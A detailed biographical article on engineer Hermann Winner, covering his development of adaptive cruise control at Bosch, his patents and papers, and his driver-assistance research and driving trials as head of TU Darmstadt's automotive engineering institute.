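# Hermann Winner: from driver assistance at Bosch to automotive engineering at TU Darmstadt

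## Education, posts and retirement in the official record

Hermann Winner is a German physicist and engineer who led the development of adaptive cruise control at the automotive supplier Robert Bosch. From 2002 to 2021 he was professor of automotive engineering at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) and headed its Institute of Automotive Engineering (Fachgebiet Fahrzeugtechnik, usually called FZD).

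Winner spent much of his career on driver assistance systems. These support the driver or briefly take over part of the driving, while the driver stays responsible. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), for example, detects the vehicle ahead and adjusts the car's speed to keep a set distance. In automated driving, the system does the driving, and at the highest levels no human supervises it or stands ready to take over. Engineers of a fully automated car therefore cannot rely on a driver to correct the system's errors, as designers of assistance systems can within limits.

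Winner worked on ACC in both predevelopment and series development, the two stages in which companies like Bosch develop such products. In predevelopment, engineers show that a technology can work, typically in a handful of test vehicles. They then prepare it for mass production in series development, when cost, reliability and the fit with each car model start to matter.

The head of a German university institute, as Winner later became, is a manager as well as a scholar. The professor lectures, sets the research themes, raises money from ministries and companies, and supervises doctoral candidates, many of whom are employees of the institute and do most of the daily project work. In TU Darmstadt's *FZD Annual Report of 2022/23* (2023), for example, Winner's successor, Steven Peters, reported a place in a federally funded project worth about €25 million in total, contract research on commercial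 vehicles, several new lectures and many doctoral exams. An FZD paper or prototype from Winner's years is therefore normally the product of a group. He certainly led the group, but one cannot infer from his post how much of a given result was his own.

### From magnetism to car electronics

TU Darmstadt's official CV, *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Hermann Winner*, gives the fullest list of his posts. He finished school in Bersenbrück in 1975 and studied physics at the University of Münster from 1976 to 1981, graduating with the German diploma. He was a research assistant at the university's Institute of Applied Physics from 1982 to 1986 and received his doctorate there in 1987.

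Winner's doctorate was on the dynamics of domain walls in metallic ferromagnets. A ferromagnet, such as a piece of iron, usually divides into small regions called domains, each magnetised in its own direction, because this takes less energy than being magnetised in a single direction throughout. Neighbouring domains are separated by a thin wall, in which the magnetisation turns from one direction to the other. An external magnetic field moves these walls, so the domains magnetised along the field grow and the others shrink. "Dynamics" here means how fast the walls move and what slows them down. In a metal, part of the drag comes from electric currents that the moving wall induces.

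None of this has much to do with cars, and Winner's title still shows the difference in training. He holds a doctorate in natural sciences (Dr. rer. nat.), while his predecessor and successor at FZD both hold engineering doctorates (Dr.-Ing.).

Winner joined Bosch in 1987 and worked until 1994 in predevelopment for measurement and information technology, at Karlsruhe, Ettlingen and Schwieberdingen. According to the CV, he was responsible for three projects there: an electrohydraulic brake, ACC, and drive-by-wire, in which electrical signals replace a mechanical link between the driver's controls and the car. The drive-by-wire project was part of PROMETHEUS, a large European research programme on road traffic. From 1995 to 2001 he headed the series development of ACC at Schwieberdingen, focusing on system development and "application", the industry's word for tuning a system to a particular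 vehicle.

Two shorter biographies match this outline. The conference biography *Hermann Winner* gives the same dates for Münster, Bosch and Darmstadt, but describes the first Bosch post as advance development for driver assistance systems, which makes the early years sound more focused on his later subject than the CV does. According to an author's note at the bookseller Schweitzer Online, he led series development from 1995 "up to the start of production"; the note gives no end date. Speakers and authors usually supply such notes themselves, so all three texts may well come from Winner or his office, which would make their agreement weaker evidence.

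The dates are nonetheless unlikely to be wrong, since employers and colleagues could easily have corrected them. The word "responsible" is easier to misread. It means that Winner answered to Bosch for a project, but it does not show who had the decisive ideas, how many engineers worked under him, or what work he took over from others.

### Standards, advisory boards and an award

During most of his time at Bosch, Winner also worked on international standards, which give manufacturers in different countries common requirements and test methods. From 1993 to 2001 he was an expert in working group 14 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) technical committee for intelligent transport systems. The group deals with vehicle and roadway warning and control systems, including ACC. Winner led the German mirror group, in which the country's experts agree on a position before the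 international meetings, for five years, but the CV does not list the years.

These years overlap with both of his Bosch posts, so he was helping to set common rules for a type of product while developing one for his employer. This is not unusual, as standards committees depend on engineers from companies because few others know the technology well enough. He therefore worked on the standards as an industry insider, and a membership entry does not show which clauses he wrote or argued over.

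According to his CV, Winner was "academic dean" of Darmstadt's department of mechanical and process engineering from 2006 to 2008. The English title could mean either Dekan, the head of the whole department, or Studiendekan, who is responsible for teaching and degree programmes.

In 2012 Winner joined the academic advisory board of the federal transport ministry, a panel of professors who write opinions on transport policy and recommend measures. In 2013 he became an academic adviser to the Deutsche Verkehrswacht, a road safety association whose local branches teach schoolchildren safe cycling, among other things. From 2012 to 2014 he also belonged to the core team of the Daimler and Benz Foundation's "Villa Ladenburg" college, a project group.

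The CV lists the two advisory posts as held "since" 2012 and 2013, but this doesn't establish that he still holds them. TU Darmstadt has evidently not updated the text since he left, because it still lists him as head of FZD and uses a name for the ministry that the government dropped in 2021. The starting years are usable, but there is no end date for either post.

The only award on the CV also dates from 2012. It is an Institutional Award from the intelligent transportation systems branch of IEEE, the international association of electrical and electronics engineers, and was given for "institutional leadership" in research and system engineering for driver assistance and safety. This is high recognition for FZD and for Winner as its head, but the citation's wording is a poor basis for crediting him with any particular invention.

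### Succession at FZD

Winner was the second head of FZD. According to TU Darmstadt's *History & Annual Reports*, Bert Breuer founded the institute in 1977 and concentrated on braking and steering. Winner took over in 2002 and shifted the focus to the safety of driver assistance.

He gave his last lecture, "How will autonomous driving escape the approval trap?", on 24 September 2021 in the university's lecture hall and media centre, with part of the audience joining by video. He used "approval trap" to mean the difficulty of proving a self-driving car safe by test driving before its release. According to TU Darmstadt's *The Last Lecture* (2021), the dean and long-standing project partners spoke, and his staff gave him an illuminated version of the FZD logo, which the institute had redesigned after he took over from Breuer. Peters, the designated successor, then talked about future research.

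Sources differ slightly on the length of Winner's tenure. According to the farewell notice, he led FZD for 20 years, while Peters, in TU Darmstadt's *FZD Jahresbericht 2021* (2022), wrote of more than 20. According to the CV, however, Winner was at Bosch until 2001 and took the Darmstadt chair in 2002. Even if he started on 1 January 2002, he had led the institute for 19 years and nine months by the end of September 2021. That can fairly be rounded to 20 years, but "more than 20" is inconsistent with the CV.

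Norbert Fecher, the institute's senior engineer, ran FZD as interim head from October 2021 to March 2022. By Peters's account, Fecher also helped him settle into the job and started renovating the offices. TU Darmstadt announced Steven Peters as professor from 1 April 2022, and he gave his inaugural lecture on 3 May. Like Winner, he came from industry. TU Darmstadt's *Prof. Dr.-Ing. Steven Peters* lists an engineering degree and a doctorate from Karlsruhe, seven years at an institute for production science there, and work at Mercedes-Benz from 2016 to 2022.

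Under Peters, FZD has kept vehicle dynamics and safe automated driving as core subjects and added machine learning and automotive computing. A newer theme is the circular car, which people can repair, update and finally recycle. In one project, which HOLM (2024) outlines, FZD's Jörn Hasenkrug requires any part that engineers cannot make durable, for technical or economic reasons, to be replaceable and recyclable. He derives a modular vehicle from this requirement and demonstrates the design virtually. Trucks have also become more important in FZD's work. Peters reported in TU Darmstadt's *FZD Annual Report of 2023/24* (2024) that Daimler Truck had handed over a Mercedes-Benz Actros for collecting driving data, and in September 2026 the institute previewed an open truck data set, according to TU Darmstadt's *News and Trending at FZD*. Also in 2026, the university's Institute of Ergonomics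 and Human Factors joined FZD as a research group.

This programme continues the subject of Winner's last lecture. In TU Darmstadt's *FZD Annual Report of 2024/25* (2025), Peters asks how anyone should approve "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a single trained model turns sensor data into driving decisions. He calls them well-performing black boxes. In his view, developers must settle the safety strategy first because it determines how the rest of the system has to be built.

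### Retired professor, not emeritus

In Germany, "emeritus" has had a narrower legal meaning than in English, where it often refers to any retired professor. An emeritus in the older German sense gave up his duties without becoming an ordinary pensioner and kept certain rights of his office. The German states largely closed this status to new appointments from the late 1970s, and professors appointed later retire much like other civil servants.

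TU Darmstadt still distinguishes retired from emeritus professors. The December 2021 issue of the university newspaper, hoch3 (2021), refers to one professor of mechanical engineering as "Prof. i. R." (in retirement) and to a deceased chemist as "Prof. (em.)". In its history of FZD, the university calls Breuer "Prof. em." but writes of Winner's "retirement", and Peters used the German equivalent, *Ruhestand*. Given this usage and his appointment as late as 2002, "retired professor" is the right description of Winner, although the evidence is a pattern of usage rather than a formal notice.

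Winner continued to supervise doctoral candidates after he retired, and two of them defended their theses within months of each other. On 8 November 2022 Philipp Rosenberger, head of a company that grew out of FZD, defended a thesis on how far one can trust simulations of the sensors in automated vehicles. Stefan Ackermann followed on 21 February 2023 with a thesis on bringing an automated car to a safe halt when something fails, as TU Darmstadt reported. That September Peters thanked Winner for supervising many doctoral theses and added that he himself was still looking forward to his first doctoral graduate. Engineering doctorates take years, so Winner was very probably finishing supervision he had begun before retiring.

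The same may be true of the papers. In 2022 he published a paper with Cheng Wang and Christoph Popp on a measure of how close an automated car is to a collision, and in 2023 one with three other co-authors on an electromagnetically actuated drum brake. *Browse by Person* on TUprints, the university's online repository, lists both under 2024 because the library re-posted them that year. He has also continued as an editor. A note in The Portobello Bookshop's listing *hermann winner* names him first among six editors and describes him as head of FZD "until 2021", so someone must have written or updated it after he left.

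## Adaptive cruise control at Bosch: papers, patents and production

Winner's three predevelopment projects at Bosch (drive-by-wire, the electrohydraulic brake and ACC) all required a computer that could act on the engine or the brakes.

### Drive-by-wire, the brake and distance control

PROMETHEUS, the programme behind the drive-by-wire project, began in the late 1980s and was short for "Program for a European Traffic with Highest Efficiency and Unlimited Safety". In a company history, Bosch (2012) traces its electronic driver assistance systems to this programme and names automated driving as the vision behind it. A car that drives itself, or just keeps its distance from the car ahead, must be able to change speed without the driver pressing a pedal. This is difficult if a cable connects the accelerator to the engine. With drive-by-wire, a sensor measures the pedal's position and a control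 unit adjusts the engine to match, so a computer can send the same kind of command as the driver.

The electrohydraulic brake applies this idea. In a conventional car, the pedal pushes fluid through pipes to the wheel brakes. Bosch's *Past future* describes a system without this connection, in which sensors measure how hard and how fast the driver presses the pedal, a control unit calculates the brake pressure, and a hydraulic unit with an electric pump produces it. Bosch dates the product to 2001, six years after Winner moved to ACC series development, so other engineers presumably did most of the work of getting it into production.

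ACC needs electronic access to the engine and brakes, but not full drive-by-wire, since it leaves the steering alone and the driver keeps an ordinary brake pedal. The chapter *Adaptive cruise control* in Konrad Reif's textbook *Fundamentals of Automotive and Engine Technology* (2014) lists an electronic engine control that can raise or cut torque, an electronic stability program (ESP) that can brake without the driver, and a data network connecting them to the radar. Bosch dates both its electronic accelerator and ESP to 1995, the year Winner took over series development. ACC could therefore build on systems that other departments had just brought to market.

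### How ACC works

Winner described adaptive cruise control (ACC) in two papers with Bosch colleagues. *Adaptive Cruise Control System Aspects and Development Trends* (Winner, Witte et al., 1996) draws on the company's experience to specify the components (a range sensor, curve sensors, actuators and a display) and discusses the control strategy and its limits. *Major Design Parameters of Adaptive Cruise Control* (Winner and Olbrich, 1998) examines how the sensor requirements depend on one another. It treats ACC as a convenience system that relieves the driver of monotonous tasks, such as following a slower vehicle.

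ACC measures the distance to the vehicle ahead with a radar sensor, which sends out waves at 76 to 77 gigahertz and receives their reflection. An echo from 150 m away returns after only a microsecond. Timing this directly is difficult, so the sensor steadily raises and lowers the transmitted frequency and compares it with that of the returning echo. The difference between the two frequencies increases with the distance to the vehicle.

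Relative speed also shifts the echo's frequency through the Doppler effect, by about 510 hertz for every metre per second. If the vehicle ahead is getting closer, this shift makes the difference between the transmitted and echo frequencies smaller while the transmitted frequency rises and larger while it falls. The sensor can therefore calculate the distance by adding the two differences and the relative speed by subtracting one from the other. It estimates the vehicle's direction by comparing the echo in several overlapping beams.

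To work out which lane the vehicle ahead is in, ACC must then predict its own car's path. The prediction usually starts from curvature, which is one divided by the radius of the bend. Dividing the yaw rate, the speed at which the car turns about its vertical axis, by the driving speed gives an estimate of the curvature. *Integration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Full-Vehicle Level*, a book from Graz University of Technology, credits this formula to a 2009 handbook chapter by Winner and two co-authors, but it follows directly from the geometry of a circle and can hardly be called a discovery.

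The Graz book also takes a more useful comparison of four estimates from that chapter. The steering angle gives a robust estimate at low speed and a poor one at high speed, while lateral acceleration does the reverse. The yaw rate gives a middling estimate at both speeds, and differences between wheel speeds give a weak one. Combining the estimates therefore makes sense for an ACC system that has to work across a wide range of speeds.

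An error of 0.0001 per metre in the estimated curvature shifts the predicted path sideways by 0.5 m at a distance of 100 m and 1.1 m at 150 m, because the shift is half the error times the distance squared. At 30 m/s, a yaw rate error of just 0.17 degrees per second causes this. The middle of a motorway lane is less than 2 m from its edge, so such a shift could make ACC brake for a lorry in the next lane or lose the car it should be following. Even a perfect measurement only describes the bend the car is in now, and the road may straighten out 100 m ahead.

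The next step is target selection, deciding which detected vehicle to follow. In the simplest method, which the Graz book also takes from Winner and his co-authors, the software considers only vehicles within a corridor of constant width along the predicted path. A wide corridor includes vehicles in neighbouring lanes, whereas a narrow one makes ACC react late when somebody cuts in. Winner and Olbrich therefore took measurement errors, uncertain prediction and overtaking into account when they determined the range in which ACC should react.

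They also related the sensor's field of view to the geometry of bends. In a chapter of Bruder and Winner's *3. Darmstädter Kolloquium* (2007), Winner and Steffen Luh associate the first generation of ACC with a field of view of four degrees to either side. Geometrically, such a sensor loses a car 50 m ahead on any bend with a radius below about 360 m. Motorway bends are normally wider, but many country roads have tighter ones.

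Once ACC has a target, it controls the time gap, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by one's own speed. For example, a gap of 1.8 s means a distance of 54 m at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and 36 m at 20 m/s. If the gap is too short, ACC reduces the engine torque and brakes only if that is not enough. If the gap is too long, it accelerates until it reaches the speed of the vehicle ahead or the speed the driver has set.

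Because ACC is a comfort system, its designers limited its braking to about 2 to 3 m/s² in the systems that Reif's textbook covers. At 2.5 m/s², a car closing at 20 m/s on a vehicle travelling at constant speed needs a gap of 80 m to slow to that vehicle's speed. If harder braking is needed, ACC sounds a warning and the driver has to brake. The driver can override ACC at any time with either pedal. The systems in the textbook did not work in city traffic because drivers could only switch them on above 30 km/h.

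### Close following, comfort and stable columns

Choosing the time gap is difficult because drivers want to follow fairly closely, passengers want a smooth ride, and drivers behind need the column to move steadily. These aims conflict because a shorter gap requires harder braking. To hold a constant time gap, a car's acceleration must equal the relative speed divided by the gap. If the vehicle ahead is suddenly 2 m/s slower, a car with a 2 s gap has to brake at 1 m/s². With a 1 s gap, it has to brake at 2 m/s², which is already near the limit allowed for ACC.

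Engineers can soften the response. A common way to write such a controller is

a = [v_rel + (d − τv) / τ_d] / τ_v

where v_rel is the speed of the vehicle ahead minus one's own speed v, d is the distance and τ is the chosen time gap. The constant τ_d determines how slowly the car corrects a wrong distance, and τ_v how gently it responds overall. A large τ_v is comfortable. But a car that responds too gently starts braking late and then has to brake harder than the car in front. The next car does the same, and a slight slowdown at the head of a column can become a standstill farther back.

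For this controller, speed fluctuations do not grow from car to car as long as

τ_v ≤ τ(1 + τ / 2τ_d)

If τ_d is 10 s, for example, τ_v can be at most 2.2 s for a time gap of 2 s and at most 1.05 s for a gap of 1 s. The car must therefore respond about twice as sharply when the gap is halved. In a real car, delays in the radar, engine and brakes lower the limit further.

The 1996 paper covered the effects of ACC on traffic flow. Its second author, Stefan Witte, wrote his doctoral thesis at Karlsruhe the same year on how distance control affects columns of traffic, so he may well have contributed more to this part of the paper than Winner did.

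According to Winner and Luh, drivers in road trials first tried out the gap settings, then split roughly evenly between those who preferred shorter gaps and those who preferred longer ones. Winner and Luh considered a minimum gap of 1.0 s sensible for safety.

### How drivers learn to use ACC

Early trials mostly tested whether drivers liked ACC, and they did, even in prototypes with considerable sensor weaknesses. Winner and Luh note that the participants were volunteers and may have been unusually keen on technology. As production approached, it became more important to find out whether drivers would recognise situations ACC could not handle.

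Matthias Weinberger, Winner and Heiner Bubb published a field test of adaptive cruise control in 2001. According to Winner and Luh, the participants drove more than 1,000 km a week and rated how easy the system was to use and how clearly they could recognise when they had to take over. A data recorder captured when they intervened, measured by the time to collision, which is the time left before impact if both vehicles keep their speeds.

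Drivers took at least two weeks to settle into stable behaviour. Those who called themselves sporty intervened late at first, to find the system's limits, and earlier towards the end. Those who preferred comfort distrusted the system at first and intervened early, then gradually later. Behaviour in a test lasting an afternoon would therefore have been untypical of how either group drove later.

Weinberger also examined how hard drivers braked after taking over. In almost 80% of cases, the average deceleration was no more than 2 m/s², which ACC could have managed itself. Winner and Luh infer that these situations were not critical. That is reasonable for those cases, but about a fifth of takeovers involved harder braking, and average deceleration is a poor measure of how close the worst of them came to an accident. Winner and Luh also don't give the number of drivers in their summary, so it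 is hard to judge how far the results apply to others.

In 1994, Becker and colleagues had ten people drive a prototype on the motorway between Cologne and Aachen while doing complex secondary tasks. Without adaptive cruise control (ACC), the drivers compensated by leaving larger gaps. With ACC, they felt safer, but they left the gap unchanged and looked away from the road for longer, up to eight seconds, in which a car at 30 m/s covers 240 m. Becker and colleagues concluded that ACC would improve safety only once it could handle critical situations better than the average driver.

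Winner and Luh write that trials like Weinberger's in effect became the state of the art for production release, the decision that a function meets its requirements and may go into mass production. Winner had helped develop the method he was judging, but the claim is plausible because manufacturers had no earlier assistance system of this kind to copy.

### Bosch's place in the market

Other companies sold ACC before Bosch did. Verpraet (2018), in *The history of adaptive cruise control*, dates the real start of ACC innovation to the mid-1990s, and Japanese manufacturers led it. From 1995, Mitsubishi offered a laser-based system in the Diamante that slowed the car through the throttle and gearbox but did not apply the brakes.

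Mercedes followed in 1999 with Distronic in the S-Class. According to Continental's *High-tech Solution for Anticipatory Driving* (2019), this was the world's first ACC with long-range radar, and it could measure up to 150 m ahead. Continental developed the system with Mercedes, so it has an interest in the claim, but Winner and Luh give the same date for the European launch. The two companies chose radar over infrared sensors, which would have been much cheaper, because radar also works in darkness and fog.

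Bosch's radar went into series production in 2000. According to BMW's service document *Active Cruise Control* (2004), BMW first installed the system, supplied by Bosch, in April 2000 as an option in the E38, the 7 Series of the time. This was very probably the first car with Bosch's ACC, since April is early in the year, but the document covers only BMWs and so doesn't rule out another make. In March 2000, Prestl, Sauer and colleagues described such systems in *The BMW Active Cruise Control ACC* as the first in cars to use information about the surrounding traffic.

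The first radar from Bosch's competitor Continental consisted of two units, each about the size of a shoebox. Olbrich, Beez and colleagues described a Bosch unit that combined the radar and the ACC controller in one housing in *A Small, Light Radar Sensor and Control Unit for Adaptive Cruise Control* (1998). They expected carmakers to sell ACC at first only in their top models and at a significant extra price, and they wanted a unit that would eventually fit small cars too.

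Bosch took 13 years to make its first million radar sensors, according to Electronic Specifier's *Bosch Manufactures One-Millionth Radar Sensor*, and reached that total in early 2013, according to Automotive World's *Bosch presents new radar sensor*. It expected to make the second million in little over a year. By then carmakers also used radar for emergency braking, and some cars had two sensors, so fewer than a million cars with Bosch's ACC can have been on the road in 2013. The ACC that Winner had brought into production remained an expensive option during its first decade.

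Winner led the development of one of the early production ACC systems, but he did not invent ACC. A German magazine published an article on radar distance control in 1980, seven years before he joined Bosch, and other companies brought ACC to market before Bosch did.

### Patents and shared credit

Winner's CV at TU Darmstadt lists "more than 100 filed patents". The aggregator Patent Leaderboard shows 83 US patents under his name, 73 of them held by Bosch. These figures count different things, and neither is a count of inventions. A filing is only an application, which the patent office may reject, and a company often files the same invention in several countries.

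Several of the US patents correspond to steps in how ACC works. US 6,230,093, granted in 2001, describes a method for determining a vehicle's probable path, a step where a small curvature error can lead the system to select the wrong target. It names Harald Michi, Bernd Lichtenberg and Werner Uhler as inventors alongside Winner. US 5,999,874, from 1999, concerns the control of a vehicle's speed, and its four inventors also wrote the 1996 paper. The same small group evidently developed the system, patented it and presented it to other engineers.

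US patent 6,941,215, granted in 2005 to Winner, Manfred Hellmann and Albrecht Irion, deals with when ACC should signal the driver to take over. The choice is delicate because drivers learn to ignore warnings that come too often, but have no time to brake if the warning comes too late.

Being named as an inventor on a patent is better evidence of a personal contribution than having headed a department. Under US law, each inventor must have contributed to the conception of at least one claim, though the contributions need not be equal. German law entitles employees to payment for inventions their employer uses, which gives colleagues a reason to object if someone adds a manager's name as a courtesy. Winner therefore probably contributed ideas to most of these patents, but the size of his share is unclear.

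The rules for authorship on papers are looser than those for inventorship on patents. Winner was first author of papers in 1996 and 1998 and probably shaped the argument of both, but a larger team did the work they report. Another 1998 paper, on the radar unit, is cited as Olbrich, Beez, Lucas, Mayer et al., which suggests that others led the hardware work while Winner concentrated on the system as a whole.

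Patent Leaderboard lists 25 of Winner's patents dated between August 1999 and July 2003, 23 of them with co-inventors. He is the sole inventor on the other two, which cover a method for detecting when a distance sensor is tilted too far up or down, and a sensor that measures both rain on the windscreen and visibility through it. These two are the easiest to credit to him personally, but neither is central to ACC.

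## Driving trials, prototypes and edited books at Darmstadt

When Winner came to Darmstadt in 2002, ACC was already on sale and its developers knew many of its weaknesses. They were less sure which to fix first, since an improvement usually costs money and often makes something else worse. From 2003 FZD studied this question in driving trials with the university's ergonomics institute (IAD). It also worked with carmakers and suppliers on sensors, system architecture, and ways to evaluate systems that brake or swerve in an emergency or assist at junctions. By 2009 driver assistance was one of FZD's core competences, according to the note on the editors in Winner, Hakuli and Wolf (2009), *Handbuch Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, an assessment that is the institute's own but that its projects support.

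### What 15 years of ACC trials had settled

In February 2007 Bruder and Winner held a colloquium on how objective driving trials are. Winner and his doctoral candidate Steffen Luh opened it with a review of about 15 years of trials with ACC. Researchers had judged the system by drivers' answers to questionnaires and by measurements such as the time gap drivers kept and the moment they intervened.

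The results on acceptance agreed, even for ACC that could not brake. Fancher and colleagues reported a large American field test of such a system in 1998, in which 84 people drove with ACC for two weeks and another 24 for five weeks. After one day, 60% felt able to recognise in time when they had to take over, and after a week 95% did. These figures measure drivers' confidence, which can be high even when they misjudge the system.

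In 1999, Nirschl and colleagues compared three versions of ACC: one that braked hard, one that braked gently, at about 1 m/s², and one that did not brake. Drivers were least sure when to intervene with the gentle version, probably because it could handle some situations but not others that looked much the same.

The measured time gaps were harder to reconcile. Without ACC, the American drivers kept an average gap of 0.8 s, while German studies reported gaps from 1.0 s to about 1.7 s. Two German studies used BMW drivers, short motorway trips and the same three gap settings, but one found an average gap of 1.1 s with ACC and the other 1.4 s, a difference of 9 m at 30 m/s.

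Winner and Luh did not regard such results as contradictory, because the trials varied so much in equipment, routes, participants and length that almost any difference could be explained. Academic incentives added to this variation, since doctoral candidates often have to develop a new method and so have little reason to repeat someone else's. They compared the studies to pieces from different jigsaw puzzles. In their view, a difference between two versions of ACC within one trial carries over to other conditions more easily than an absolute figure does.

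They called for common trial standards and for metrics that would predict drivers' opinions from measured data. Muriel Didier's work at IAD had already shown that such prediction is difficult. Didier had 36 people drive two production cars with comparable ACC systems. The questionnaires detected even small differences in comfort, but Didier found no clear link between comfort and how often drivers overrode ACC with the accelerator or interrupted it by braking.

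Winner and Luh also advised developers to save trials for questions they could not settle from experience. Trials are expensive. They also come late, because a function has to be nearly finished before drivers test it, or they will judge its remaining faults. Simulation might have avoided this, but in 2007 Winner and Luh knew of no way to use it to predict drivers' opinions.

### Luh's test of a wider field of view

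Luh's doctoral project, *Untersuchung des Einflusses des horizontalen Sichtbereichs eines ACC-Sensors auf die Systemperformance* (2006), used a comparison within one trial to examine how the horizontal field of view of an ACC sensor affects system performance. Bosch's second ACC radar covered eight degrees to either side instead of four, so in practice Luh was testing how much the new generation had improved.

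Thirty men aged 40 to 71 each drove a 191 km loop near Darmstadt twice in one day, once with each field of view. The loop included motorways, country roads and a stretch with hairpin bends. Both drives used the same eight-degree sensor, but for one drive Luh's software ignored everything outside four degrees, so nothing else about the car changed. Half the men started with the narrow view and half with the wide one, so that practice or tiredness could not favour either. A camera recorded the road ahead, and the drivers filled in a questionnaire after each trip.

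| | Four degrees to either side | Eight degrees to either side |
|---|---|---|
| Bends driven while following a vehicle | 2,592 | 2,677 |
| Times ACC lost the vehicle ahead | 1,335 | 442 |
| Driver interventions in these bends | 231 | 122 |
| Cut-ins detected only after they had begun | 35% | 10% |

Winner and Luh reported that the narrow view lost 3.5 times as many targets in bends as the wide one, but their own counts give a ratio of about three to one. Taking the 50% mark in the data on lost targets as the limit, they also worked out that the narrow view could handle bends down to a radius of 400 m and the wide view down to 140 m.

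Simple geometry explains most of this. To see a vehicle at distance d on a bend of radius R, the sensor has to look sideways by about d/2R radians. The distance is the time gap τ multiplied by the speed, and the speed in a bend is √(aR), where a is the lateral acceleration the driver accepts. The required angle is therefore

θ ≈ (τ/2) · √(a/R)

By this formula, doubling a sensor's field of view should reduce the smallest bend radius it can handle to a quarter, from 400 m to 100 m. The measured radius was 140 m. Winner and Luh attribute the difference to drivers accepting more lateral acceleration in tight bends, so that they drive faster than the calculation assumes and follow at a greater distance. An increase from 2 to 2.8 m/s² would account for the whole difference.

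Drivers gained less than you would expect from these numbers. When ACC loses its target in a bend, a routine that developers call "blind-flight control" keeps the car from accelerating abruptly, and the target usually reappears soon. With the narrow view, drivers intervened in response to only about one loss in seven. The participants noticed that the wide view lost fewer vehicles, but Luh found no significant difference in how they rated the need to intervene.

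The result for cut-ins was more disappointing. Before the trial, 25 of the 30 men had complained that ACC was late to recognise vehicles cutting in or missed them altogether. The wider sensor detected them a median of 0.7 s earlier at distances up to 20 m, but ACC selected them as targets only 0.15 s earlier on average. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, so a wider sensor was evidently the wrong remedy.

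In a separate series of drives, Luh looked for the best width of the corridor in which ACC selects its target. The team set the corridor to 8 m, far too wide, recorded how far each selected vehicle was from its centre, and used the video to mark each selection as right or wrong. For any narrower corridor they could then add up the correct targets it would miss and the wrong ones it would still include:

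cost = missed targets + k · wrong targets

The factor k expresses how much worse it is to brake for a vehicle in the next lane than to miss one in the car's own lane. Luh's best widths were 3.5 m on winding country roads, 2.9 m on straighter ones, 2.6 m on two-lane motorways and 1.9 m on motorways with three to five lanes, where there is often traffic on both sides. Because k cannot be measured, the method still relied on a developer's judgement, though it made that judgement explicit. Winner and Luh called their choice of values largely arbitrary and noted that the settings in cars of the time corresponded to a k of 10 to 30.

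No women and nobody under 40 took part, and all the drives were in daylight. Luh defended the selection with unpublished company data on who buys ACC. The selection matters more for the questionnaires than for the radar measurements, which depend little on who is driving. Winner and Luh admitted that none of the results surprised experienced developers. The trial gave them figures for what they had only suspected, and a reason not to pay for an even wider sensor in standard ACC.

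According to Luh's foreword, Bosch paid for the research, and Winner started the project with Albrecht Irion and Thilo Leineweber of Bosch. Winner then supervised it through critical discussions and gave Luh a good deal of freedom. Irion was also a co-inventor with Winner on the patent for take-over signals, so Winner was still working with former colleagues on a problem they had shared at Bosch. Winner probably had a large part in choosing the question, while the trial and its analysis were mainly Luh's work. Bosch had an interest in a good result for its new sensor, but the finding on cut-ins suggests that this did not distort the work.

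### Conduct-by-Wire: ordering manoeuvres

Conduct-by-Wire was an attempt to replace the way people drive, whereas Luh's trial improved an existing system. In *Conduct-by-wire*, Winner and Hakuli (2006) argued that each new assistance system adds switches and displays, and that drivers increasingly have to remember which mode the car is in. They proposed a single system that takes orders from the driver, such as "change lane", and then does the steering, accelerating and braking.

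Conduct-by-Wire builds on a model by the engineer Edmund Donges, who divided driving into navigation (choosing a route), guidance (choosing manoeuvres and a path) and stabilisation (keeping the car on that path). In an ordinary car the driver handles stabilisation directly, through the steering wheel and pedals. In Conduct-by-Wire the driver acts at the guidance level instead. This requires drive-by-wire throughout the car. The driver remains responsible for the driving. In H-Mode, a rival concept of the time, the driver and the automation steer together, like a rider and a horse, and the driver can take tighter or looser control.

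The German Research Foundation funded the project, and the two Darmstadt institutes split the work. IAD studied the driver's side. In *How to conduct a car?*, for example, Kauer, Schreiber and Bruder (2010) worked through a change to the right-hand lane, including how the system should behave and what it should display. FZD worked on the car's side, where Hakuli, Kluin and colleagues developed the driving functions with simulation software (*Development and Validation of Manoeuvre-based Driver Assistance Functions for Conduct-by-wire*, 2010). An order from the driver activates a pair of these functions, one for speed and one for steering, which calculate the path.

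All this work covered roads without junctions. After a left turn is ordered at a junction, someone still has to decide when it is safe to cross the path of other traffic. Geyer's dissertation under Winner, *Entwicklung und Evaluierung eines kooperativen Interaktionskonzepts an Entscheidungspunkten* (2013), divided such manoeuvres at "gates", points that the car may pass only after a decision to continue. Geyer designed three versions, in which the driver decides alone, the car suggests a decision, or the car decides and the driver can overrule it. If no decision comes, the car brakes gently, then harder, and stops at the gate.

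Forty-two people tried the concept at simulated city junctions. When the automation assessed the traffic correctly, they passed every junction safely. Geyer also deliberately made it miss other road users. Nobody crashed in the version where the car made the decisions, but two participants crashed in the version with suggestions. Both said they had relied on the display.

Two crashes are too few to show that suggestions are more dangerous than automatic decisions. The more informative result is that many participants ignored the suggestion when deciding, which protected them from its errors but also made it of little use to them. The middle version can help or mislead only people who trust it.

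Another difficulty was that decisions typically took two to five seconds, longer than the two seconds Geyer had derived from studies of ordinary driving. In five seconds a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 m, so its sensors would have to detect crossing traffic well before the junction. Geyer found that with the limited sensor range of the time, the car would have to drive more slowly, and that buildings or other vehicles would often block the sensors' view, as they block a human driver's.

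The simulation also left out sensor noise and bad weather, and Geyer warned against applying its results directly to a real car. Participants liked the concept on the whole, but they were fond of technology and had only just encountered the concept. Their willingness to use it on real roads fell as the automation took over more of the decision. Winner and Hakuli had promised a simpler way to drive. Geyer's work casts doubt on that promise at junctions, because the driver has to order the manoeuvre and then watch over each gate.

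Winner's early role is the clearest. He was first author of the 2006 paper, and Geyer traces the basic diagram of the concept to a 2005 paper by Winner and colleagues. After that, younger researchers did most of the published work. Winner was the last of four authors on the 2010 paper about driving functions and the third of five on Geyer, Hakuli and colleagues (2011), *Development of a Cooperative System Behavior for a Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*. He did not co-write the later handbook chapter, Franz, Kauer and colleagues (2016), *Conduct-by-Wire*, although he edited the book.

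### From driver assistance to automated driving

That handbook grew out of the lectures on driver assistance systems that Winner had given since 2002. Existing German books covered particular aspects, such as control, but none covered the whole field. For the first edition, in 2009, 95 experts wrote 44 chapters. About 70 of them worked or had worked for companies, including 21 at Continental, which also supported the book. Only 14 came from TU Darmstadt. The handbook was therefore largely the industry's account of its own technology, which made it well informed but not independent.

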